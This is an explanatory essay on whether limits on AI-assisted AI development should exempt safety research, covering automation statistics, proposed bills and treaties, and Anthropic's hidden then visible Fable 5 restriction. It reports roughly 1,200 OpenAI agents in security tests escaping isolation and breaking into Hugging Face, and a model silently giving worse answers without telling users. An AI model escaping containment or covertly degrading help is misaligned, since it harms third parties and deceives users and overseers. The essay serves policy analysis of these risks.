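# Exempting AI safety research from limits on AI-assisted AI development

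## Why would limits on AI-assisted AI development need an exemption for safety research?

AI-assisted AI development is the use of AI systems to do or speed up the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. During 2026 it became the normal way of working at the largest AI companies, and legislators, campaigners and some of the companies have proposed or adopted limits on it. Most of them fear recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI. People inside the companies share this fear, including Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), who wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

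Safety researchers also use the same tools. Safety research consists of alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals and keep to the limits their developers intend), interpretability research (studying what happens inside an AI model when it produces an output) and the evaluation of AI systems for dangerous behaviour or abilities. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. A safety exemption is a provision that frees safety research from a limit on AI-assisted AI development.

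### How much AI research AI now does

Building a leading AI model takes engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computing clusters and monitor the training runs. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Developers first used AI for the engineering. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

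Anthropic concedes that lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but Claude also runs experiments. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

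People still have an advantage over AI models in choosing what to do. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. The judge preferred the best model's step 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

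Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a broadest estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the share in March at 1%. Claude "leads" when it is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects and approves, according to the definition quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the measured work and ran none of it with full autonomy.

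The method calls for some caution because it relied on Claude's own assessments. As the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, Claude studied how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude assigned the grades. A share of tasks is also not the same as a share of progress, since the tasks left to people may matter most.

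METR, an outside nonprofit evaluation group, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times with other companies' models included. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The range is wide enough to leave open whether AI has already changed the pace of the field or there is hardly any acceleration to explain.

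### The worry, and the main reason to doubt it

Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as prominent academics, describe the feared cycle. AI systems that are good at research act as extra researchers and produce better AI systems, which then add even more research capacity. Because the gains come from software, a company can use each improvement almost immediately, without waiting years for new chip factories.

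Whether the cycle speeds up or slows down depends on how fast good ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with the "returns to research effort", *r*, which is roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research and *r* is exactly 1, the growing AI workforce just offsets the growing difficulty, and progress continues at a steady rate. Progress slows if *r* is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. The estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

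Speed is only part of the danger. As people drop out of the process, they lose the chance and the expertise to notice faults, and a misaligned system (one whose aims differ from its developers') could corrupt the training of its successors. The paper cites an incident involving roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests in isolation. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

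The most doubtful assumption here is that nothing else got in the way. When one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit how much faster the whole can go, a principle that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and people did the last tenth at their old speed, the whole would go only ten times faster. Anthropic has already run into a mild version of this problem, with human review becoming the bottleneck as the amount of code grew sharply. Computing power could be a harder limit. The limited data suggest that software alone cannot sustain the explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow that much.

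There is little direct evidence for the full cycle. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, with people still auditing the results. The computer scientist Conitzer (2026) notes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI's successes in mathematics and programming do not establish that an AI could design a much better successor alone. Researchers' opinions are mixed. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. The interviews, held in August and September 2025, predate most of the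 figures above.

The question of an exemption comes up even if we don't know whether AI-assisted AI development would cause an intelligence explosion. A government may reasonably limit such development because it thinks an explosion is possible, and the limit would then affect safety researchers whether or not one would have happened.

### What safety researchers do all day

An alignment researcher typically has a guess about why a model misbehaves, or about what kind of training would stop it. To test the guess, the researcher writes training data, fine-tunes a model on it, and compares that model with one that did not get the training in a set of test situations. Researchers spend most of the day working on code, dealing with failed runs, and reading what the models wrote.

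A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. Interpretability researchers record those numbers while the model processes thousands of passages, and look for patterns that occur with a recognisable idea, such as a place name or an intention to deceive. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes as predicted. This requires access to the model's internals, and often requires training a second, smaller model to sort the patterns.

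To test a model, evaluators write tasks, put the model in a sealed computing environment with tools, run it many times and study the transcripts. METR's workstreams include measuring autonomous abilities and AI research skills, and developing methods to test how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour (METR, 2025). Evaluators need the newest models for this work, because testing last year's models reveals little about the dangers of this year's. AI companies give METR model access and usage credits, and it uses the credits for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

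A capability researcher would recognise nearly all of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides AI development into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, and safety projects go through all of these phases too. A coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs code by itself) that can fix a crashed training run can do so whatever the run is for. OpenAI says the automated AI researcher it aims to build "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

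Safety research also runs on the same processors as other AI research and development, but uses far less computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of the computing power it devoted to AI research and development in one week of July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less computing power than training leading models, so the 6% understates the effort. A limit that applied only to very large amounts of computing power might therefore miss much safety research even without an exemption, but a limit on using AI agents for research would directly restrict it.

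### The dilemma

A rule against AI agents doing AI research, with no exemption for safety, would have forbidden an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. The experiment addressed whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may soon have to supervise systems more able than themselves. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed and tested their own hypotheses, closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the experiment does not show that AI has solved alignment.

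The loss would be worse under a limit that ends only when safety research succeeds. Kaplan describes such a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, in which companies would agree on thresholds of model ability and refuse to cross each one until their capacity to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. If the limit also slowed research on understanding and monitoring AI, it would last longer.

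The case for an exemption is stronger the more one expects AI to help with alignment. Conitzer welcomes some of that help but thinks that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction, because building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work people did, and they would have to get it right. OpenAI itself does not assume that alignment will keep pace with capabilities. Someone who shares these doubts will see less to lose from a strict limit. Safety researchers would still lose something, since they now use AI mostly for routine work such as coding, debugging and sorting through transcripts.

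A loose exemption, by contrast, would allow some of the work that the limits are meant to stop. Much safety research is dual use, meaning that it has both a harmless or beneficial use and a dangerous one. A test of whether a model can do AI research also gives developers a target to train towards, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. It is hard to say how far safety research can be separated from research that makes models more capable. Even where the difference is clear to the researcher, an outsider may see only similar code running on similar machines, and a company under competitive pressure has a strong incentive to label its work as safety research.

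OpenAI's records for the summer of 2026 show how readily research shifts to whatever a restriction leaves open. On August 7, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company confined work on it to more secure environments. Over the following week, the processors allotted to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59%, while the allotment for other models rose by 17%, enough to replace about 85% of what Astra had lost. This shift was allowed, because the restriction covered one model and researchers were free to use others. An exemption for safety research would also leave some work open, so it matters who checks which projects qualify. OpenAI had in practice run a small exemption of this kind in the weeks before August 7, when it paused some of its training. The company sorted its own projects, and by its account most of the Astra experiments still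 running were tests of safety and security improvements.

Any test for the exemption will misclassify some work. A stricter test produces more false positives, meaning permitted requests or projects wrongly treated as restricted, and a looser one lets more capability work through.

### Publishing, access and the work itself

A rule can restrict the publication of results. The traditional methods are prepublication review, in which researchers submit papers to an authority before publishing them, and prior restraint, in which a government bans speech before it occurs. US courts rarely allow prior restraint. Private agreements can have a similar effect. METR's safety evaluation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omitted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact it and wanted to remove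 information that could speed up other developers.

A rule can also restrict access to a tool, by requiring a licence for it or by blocking certain uses of it. AI companies block uses with classifiers, automated filters that sort requests to a model into permitted and restricted ones. Anthropic's limits on what Claude Fable 5 would help with are restrictions of this kind.

A limit can also restrict the work itself, regardless of who does it or whether the results are shared outside the organisation. Chan and colleagues, for instance, suggest that governments develop ways to pause particular automated research jobs in data centres.

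An exemption from one of these limits may not help with another. For example, freedom to publish doesn't help an interpretability researcher whose coding agent has refused the task, and an approved account with an AI company doesn't help if the law forbids the experiment. All of these limits can also have a chilling effect, in which people abandon permitted activity out of fear or uncertainty about a rule.

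### Why export and cryptography controls are the precedents

The United States has tried for decades to control dual-use knowledge without shutting down its own universities. Its two main sets of export rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), for civilian and dual-use items, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), for military ones. Both contain a fundamental research exclusion, which exempts the results of basic and applied research if they are ordinarily published and shared widely. Both also apply within the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the country counts as an export to that person's home country. The same tension between control and research led to open fights between officials and researchers over cryptography papers and software, which were useful to both banks and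 foreign armies. These rules are old enough that there is a record of how people drew exemptions, argued over them and got around them.

Export controls are a much better precedent for limits on publication and access than for limits on the work itself, because they exist to keep things from foreigners. An American company with American staff could generally develop a controlled technology at home without an export licence, and Americans could write and use any ciphers they liked. Even the deemed-export rule depends on the nationality of the person who receives the information. A limit on AI development would restrict what a company does in its own buildings with its own employees, since a runaway cycle of self-improvement would be as dangerous in California as abroad. The fundamental research exclusion also depends on whether researchers mean to share their results. Capability researchers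 publish too, so a safety exemption has to depend on the purpose of the research instead.

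## What do current bills, treaty drafts and policy proposals say about safety research?

Most current bills, treaty drafts and policy proposals do not mention safety research. Members of the US Congress have put forward three plans to ban AI that builds better AI, and neither the sponsors' summaries nor the press accounts describe an exemption for safety research. The most detailed treaty draft would let an international agency decide which research may continue. Only the policy papers treat safety research separately, as work that companies should turn to when AI-assisted AI development becomes too dangerous. None of these texts had become law by December 2026.

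### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) introduced the broadest bill, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI development. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance over a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts.

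A different provision would affect AI researchers first, because it extends the ban to any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, even if the system never leaves the company. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The list also includes a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

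These traits cover both the tools of safety research and its subject matter. An agent that can run an interpretability experiment can also run a capability experiment, so a laboratory could not lawfully keep one for either purpose. Deceiving humans is also one of the traits, and alignment researchers sometimes train a small model to do this so they can test whether a detector catches it. A judge might find that such a small model could never lead to superintelligence, but few researchers would want to risk being taken to court.

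According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the pause would apply to systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more arithmetic operations. It would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

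How far the pause would stop safety research depends on what counts as development. An interpretability researcher who records a finished model's activations does not change the model, so they could argue that the pause does not apply. An alignment researcher who fine-tunes the same model has a weaker argument, because fine-tuning produces a new version. Neither argument helps against the precursor ban, which covers possession alone.

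The pause also differs from the thresholds that OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed, which companies could not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had caught up. The end of the pause depends on hiring and rule-making, so slow safety research would not prolong it. But the department would have to write its safety rules without the findings that faster research might have produced.

A person who breaks the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Criminal liability extends to recklessness, according to Reason, so a researcher could commit a crime without intending a violation. If a company's evaluators found that its model can deceive people or speed up AI research, their results would show that the company possesses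 a banned system. A company that declined to test might be reckless, but it would not have produced that evidence against itself.

The sponsors' summary contains no exemption for safety research. The nearest thing to one is the new department's duty to monitor frontier systems (the most advanced ones) for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities. Removing a capability requires working on the system and then checking that the capability is gone, so the department would have to allow some alignment work and evaluation on systems that the bill bans. But this would only cover fixing existing systems under government supervision, and would not help a university laboratory with a new idea about deception.

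The main complaint in Reason is that the bill would punish people for what a system could do, even if it has caused no harm, and would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors' press release supports the point about existing AI, since they wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", which is very close to the first trait on their list. Casar has told critics that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Sanders argues that it is irresponsible to let AI leaders continue if they admit they are losing control. That is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks the bill overreacts to the danger, but it doesn't help safety researchers, who would lose current models as well as future ones.

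Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also objects to the bill, but from a position much closer to the sponsors'. Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. Marcus could accept a pause of several years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment, but thinks a permanent ban adopted by the United States alone goes too far. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements, but the American ban would not wait for them. Marcus's pause would need a safety exemption even more than the bill does, because the pause could end only if alignment research continued during it.

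The bill, S. 5493, has not passed and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its prospects look poor. The week it was introduced, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and the Alliance for Secure AI, which itself campaigns for limits, called for "a more measured approach".

### Bans aimed at self-improvement

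Casar has since suggested a smaller bill, though it was still only an idea in November. Early that month, a day after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Casar posted "Ban RSI", using the abbreviation for recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on November 11, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority for the new Congress and might attract Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

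Whether safety research needs an exemption would depend mostly on how a ban defines the term. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* applies it to the full automation of AI research, with no need for human intervention. People still supervise even the work that Claude leads at Anthropic, so a ban with that definition would restrict almost nothing that companies do now, and safety researchers would not need an exemption.

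But capability researchers would be just as free, and a company could comply by having one employee approve each step. If Casar instead borrowed the phrase about automating or greatly accelerating AI research, the ban would take effect much earlier in the cycle and also stop much safety research.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a more elaborate bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill, which Khanna summarized for the broadcaster CNBC. It would ban models that recursively self-improve, and models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, focusing on those of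 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Independent auditors inside each leading company would report directly to the agency.

Safety researchers could continue their work with agency approval, an option the Sanders-Casar summary does not include. A team studying how a model rewrites its own objectives could apply for permission, but it would apparently go through the same process as a team building a stronger product, since the reported summary describes no faster route for safety work. The focus on four companies might spare a university group that trains its own small models. It would be less help to the many researchers who study those companies' models or use them to write code.

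The criminal penalties could also reach safety work. Employees would face them for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. Evaluators often disable a model's safeguards to learn what it could do for someone who had bypassed them. A sensible agency would make an exception for this in its testing standards, which the bill would already require it to set. Khanna is somewhat less likely to overlook such problems because the bill draws on talks with METR, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade Research, nonprofits that work on AI safety. Khanna wants the bill "to give voice to the AI safety community".

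Khanna's plan, announced at the end of September 2026 with only a summary, relies on approvals from an agency that does not yet exist. Safety researchers who needed approval could not get it in the months or years before the agency opened. An interim permission for evaluation and alignment work would solve this problem, but it would need a definition of such work, which the reported summary does not include.

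Two other bills avoid the question of exempting safety research by regulating something other than research. One is Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill (text on congress.wiki), which would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system in interstate or foreign commerce without meeting the bill's requirements, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. Research that stays inside a laboratory is not deployment in commerce, so it needs no exemption. But a company could also run a cycle of AI self-improvement for a long time without selling anything, and the bill would not cover it.

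*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the office of Representative Brad Sherman, argues that society spends trillions of dollars on making AI more powerful and does "virtually no research" on keeping it from developing ambitions of its own. That overstates the neglect, since AI companies do some safety research themselves. The proposal's focus on the shortage of safety research is still a useful contrast with the bans, whose sponsors have concentrated on what to stop.

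### The model treaty

If Anyone Builds It, the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, carries a model treaty against superintelligence. Its Article VIII deals with research directly, and in more detail than any of the bills seem to. The stated purpose is to prevent research that advances the frontier of AI capabilities or makes the treaty harder to enforce. Five categories count as Restricted Research:

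- better methods of creating frontier models, if they would make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use;
- ways to train models across scattered sites or on ordinary consumer hardware;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

An international body called the ISIA would have a Research Controls division, which would classify each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled Research and open it to the division's review. They would have to prevent Banned Research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The ban on teaching and publishing would raise free-speech objections in the United States, as limits on cryptography research did. Article VIII sets no prison terms or fines and leaves each country to enforce the rules on its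 own territory.

The article names neither interpretability nor safety research, so their status depends on how its categories are worded. Most interpretability and evaluation work seems to fall outside those categories. For example, a researcher who looks for the pattern that a model forms when it intends to deceive someone is not improving a method of creating models.

The first category, however, depends on the research's effects, whatever the researcher's purpose. Suppose an interpretability team finds that half of a model's internal components do nothing useful. Engineers could remove that half and run the model more cheaply, so the finding would have improved the efficiency of AI use, though the team could hardly have known this when it began. Alignment research is more likely to fall into this category, because a new way to train a model to follow its developers' intentions is a method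 of creating models and usually makes them more useful.

The third category could also cover work by safety researchers. Some of them distrust machine learning because nobody can interpret the models it produces, and they would like to replace it with designs that people can inspect and prove things about. Article VIII restricts this research even when its purpose is safety.

Classification as Controlled would let such projects continue under supervision, so the treaty works somewhat like a licensing system. The division would answer researchers' questions about the boundaries and could move them as conditions change. This flexibility is useful because a definition written around today's methods could soon be out of date. The draft's notes give the example of AlphaGo, a leading AI system of 2016, whose development does not fit neatly into the stages by which companies build models today.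 The notes also cite Congress's 1954 revision of the Atomic Energy Act to permit a civilian nuclear industry, which meant sharing some secret data with private companies.

But this flexibility also means that a researcher who begins a permitted three-year project has no guarantee that it will still be permitted in the third year. Researchers have the right to ask the division for a ruling, but that helps only if the division answers quickly and keeps to its answers, and Article VIII requires neither. An express category for interpretability and evaluation would give researchers more certainty, though capability researchers could also try to fit their work into it.

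All of this assumes that governments would sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025), a related draft, concedes that the political will does not yet exist. Scher expects that the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time, but that advances in AI, which have continued for a year since, could weaken it.

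### Pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools to "pace" automated AI development. The letter did not specify what pacing would involve. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) tried to define the term in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

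In their version, analysts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move staff and computing power out of that activity. Some of these resources could go into spreading existing AI, such as by running current models for more customers or building new applications. The rest could go into research that makes further automation safer, either by improving the models or by making society more resilient to them.

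Safety research would therefore gain resources just as capability research lost them. No other text considered here is as favorable to safety research. Fist and colleagues suggest incentives but no penalties, and they expect that even paced automated research could improve AI much faster than today. They do not specify who would set the thresholds. The nearest candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body. They would like it to receive at least $84 million a year and to write guidelines on rapid capability growth.

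A threshold on an activity can conflict with a preference for a purpose. Suppose the threshold applies to teams of AI agents that design and run their own training experiments. An alignment project that used such a team would be doing the activity the company is supposed to move away from, for the purpose it is supposed to move towards. The policy would have to specify whether the activity or the purpose counts. If the purpose counts, companies would have an incentive to label every project as safety research. OpenAI quickly shifted processors away from Astra in August, and a company could plausibly redirect its resources just as fast on paper only.

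Fist and colleagues acknowledge that much of this is unresolved, including which activities to pace, where the resources should go and whether the government should influence that choice at all. They answer the charge of vagueness by arguing that unprepared governments do worse. If something goes badly wrong, the public will demand action, and governments may respond with a crude measure such as the proposed ban on AI data centres. That would slow AI research, but it would also deny new computing power to people working on other problems, including safety researchers.

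The evidence for acting has grown a little since they wrote. In August they could cite independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI that showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. METR's November estimate, though uncertain, suggests some acceleration.

Fist and colleagues report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark have all publicly suggested they would support pacing, which would restrain their companies.

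Chan and colleagues offer governments a wider set of options, again without penalties. Governments could let companies continue only if they have adequate safety measures, such as close monitoring of their automated research, or could cap how far capabilities may rise within a given period. In principle, a cap needs no exemption for safety research, because it limits the outcome and lets the company choose its research. A team could run as many automated interpretability experiments as it liked, as long as the results didn't make the models more capable. But the cap would depend on measuring capability well, and companies would have reason to hide their progress from the tests.

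They also suggest that certain evaluations of automated research systems be run on isolated networks. This limits safety research, but with good reason. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking security tests at the time, and a blanket exemption for evaluation would have covered those tests.

Alongside the limits, Chan and colleagues would let governments support alignment and safety research through tax incentives, grants of computing power, prizes and promises to buy the results. Subsidising the wrong project does less harm than exempting it, because the subsidy wastes some money, while the exemption might allow the dangerous work that the limit was meant to prevent. But a subsidy doesn't help someone whose experiment is illegal. Chan and colleagues also worry that a government could abuse a badly designed mechanism to slow research at every company except its favourite.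 Officials who could decide what counts as safety research would have the same power, less visibly.

### China's draft export controls

China's draft export controls of October 2026 exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, whether or not it concerns safety. The exemption would cover a published interpretability method, but also a published method for training stronger models. It would not cover a safety technique that a company has kept private.

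This test is much easier to apply than one based on purpose, since an official can check whether a paper exists without judging why someone wrote it. It also encourages researchers to publish, which usually helps safety research. But it encourages capability researchers to publish too, and publishing a dangerous method does not make it safe. This may not matter much for an export rule, because foreigners can already read what is public. The test would fail as a model for limits on AI-assisted AI development, since a company could exempt any technique by publishing it.

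### The texts compared

| Text and status | What it restricts | Who decides, and the penalty | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (introduced September 2026, not passed) | Superintelligence and any system with a precursor trait; a pause on systems above 10²⁵ training operations | New Department of Artificial Intelligence; up to 20 years in prison, "corporate death penalty" | No exemption in the sponsors' summary |
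| Human Control Over AI Act (announced September 2026) | Models that recursively self-improve or change their own objectives or controls | New federal agency; criminal penalties for disabling safeguards or knowing unauthorised deployment | Possible with agency approval; no separate route reported |
| Casar's "skinny bill" (an idea as of November 2026) | Recursive self-improvement, still undefined | Not yet specified | Not mentioned |
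| Model treaty, Article VIII (draft) | Five categories of AI and chip research | ISIA's Research Controls division; enforcement by each country | Not named; allowed if outside the categories, supervised if Controlled |
| Pacing proposal of Fist and colleagues (August 2026) | Automated research above risk thresholds | Left open, with guidelines from CAISI; incentives only | Receives the redirected resources |
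| Options from Chan and colleagues (2026) | The pace and conditions of automated AI research | Governments; no penalties proposed | Eligible for subsidies; some evaluations confined to isolated networks |
| China's draft export controls (October 2026) | Exports of listed AI technology | Chinese government | Exempt only if already public |

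## What happened when Anthropic limited its model's help with AI development?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden limit that made the model less helpful for building advanced AI. Researchers, including safety researchers, objected within hours, and by the end of the next day Anthropic had promised to make the limit visible. Neither the hidden version nor the visible one exempted safety research.

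### What Anthropic disclosed

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that restrict its help in dangerous fields. Mythos 5 has some of those restrictions lifted and went only to a small group of vetted partners.

The launch announcement named three restricted fields: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests in these fields, and the user would see a notice. A fourth field, "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced large language models, appeared only in section 1.5 of the system card, the 319-page safety document that came with the release. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the passage.

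Anthropic gave three examples of such work: building pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares and feeds text to a new model), building the infrastructure that spreads training over many processors, and designing chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but it would give worse answers without telling the user. Anthropic could weaken the answers by changing the text that reached the model, retraining a small part of the model, or using steering vectors, which are patterns that engineers add to a model's internal numbers to push its behaviour in a particular direction.

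Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that early prototypes of the limits, which deliberately weakened the model, caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress. The version that Anthropic launched did not increase the signs of distress.

Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, most of it from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The limit could therefore affect a large share of those organisations' requests. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, for instance, it could affect up to 30% of their requests.

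Anthropic set the limit mainly because Claude might speed up other developers, whose models could be as dangerous as Anthropic's and less well protected. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but those terms do little to stop a company that is willing to break them.

The same document suggests that the danger was not yet acute. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff, and it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The limit could still be reasonable, since a model can give a rival useful help long before it can replace a research team. But Anthropic was guarding against a risk of very uncertain size, and the limit hindered other people's research.

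### Why safety researchers could not tell whether it covered them

The three examples all describe infrastructure for training models, which some safety researchers also need. To test whether leaving dangerous texts out of the training data makes a model safer, a team has to build a pretraining pipeline. Interpretability researchers who study large models need software that spreads the work over many processors.

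The word "frontier" doesn't help much, because it describes the scale and ambition of a project, and a single request seldom shows either. Someone who asks Claude to fix a slow data loader might be working on a university's small model or on a competitor to Claude. The classifier's only evidence is the code and whatever the user has written around it.

A researcher could have tested the other filters by trying a few requests and watching for the notice, but with this one Fable 5 answered without a notice whether or not the filter had acted. A poor answer might have been caused by the filter, an ordinary mistake or a badly worded question. Within a day of the release, safety researchers had compared notes and found that they could not work out whether the limit covered their projects, and some had become very reluctant to use Fable 5 for research at all. If Anthropic's estimate was right,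 the filter would not have affected most of their requests, but they had no way to tell which.

Evaluators had a worse problem, because a hidden limit distorts their measurements. Suppose an evaluator tests how much AI research Fable 5 can do by asking it to build a training pipeline. If the filter weakens the answer, the evaluator will underestimate the model, and nothing in the transcript will show that the filter interfered. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics feared this kind of damage to academic benchmarking and to AI research in the public interest.

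Experiments that merely use Claude as a tool could go wrong in the same way. A researcher might ask it to write the code for two training methods and then compare the results. If the filter weakened the code for only one method, the comparison would show a difference that had nothing to do with the methods.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, made the most pointed version of the complaint in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user "categorically misaligned AI". Safety researchers do worry a great deal about models that pretend to help while holding back. Comparing Anthropic's model to these is a little unfair to the company, which chose the behaviour and said so publicly. But for a user who gets a suspicious answer, it makes no practical difference whether the model or its developer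 decided to hold back.

### From a hidden limit to a visible one

Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday, June 10. An unnamed spokesperson told Fortune that "we made the wrong tradeoff", and the company revised the system card the next day. Under the new rule, a classifier detects requests for help with frontier AI development and passes them to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it does with requests about hacking and biology.

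Anthropic's own apps switch users to Opus automatically. Developers who connect their software directly to the model get a refusal with a stated reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Many safety researchers connect this way and leave agents running unattended for hours, so an unexpected refusal could halt an experiment overnight.

Users also lose real capability when the weaker model answers. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems from real projects, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 solved 80% and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%. On the Diamond subset of FrontierCode, another coding test, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%. The rule sends requests to the newest Opus model, so the gap shrinks when Anthropic improves Opus and grows when it improves Fable.

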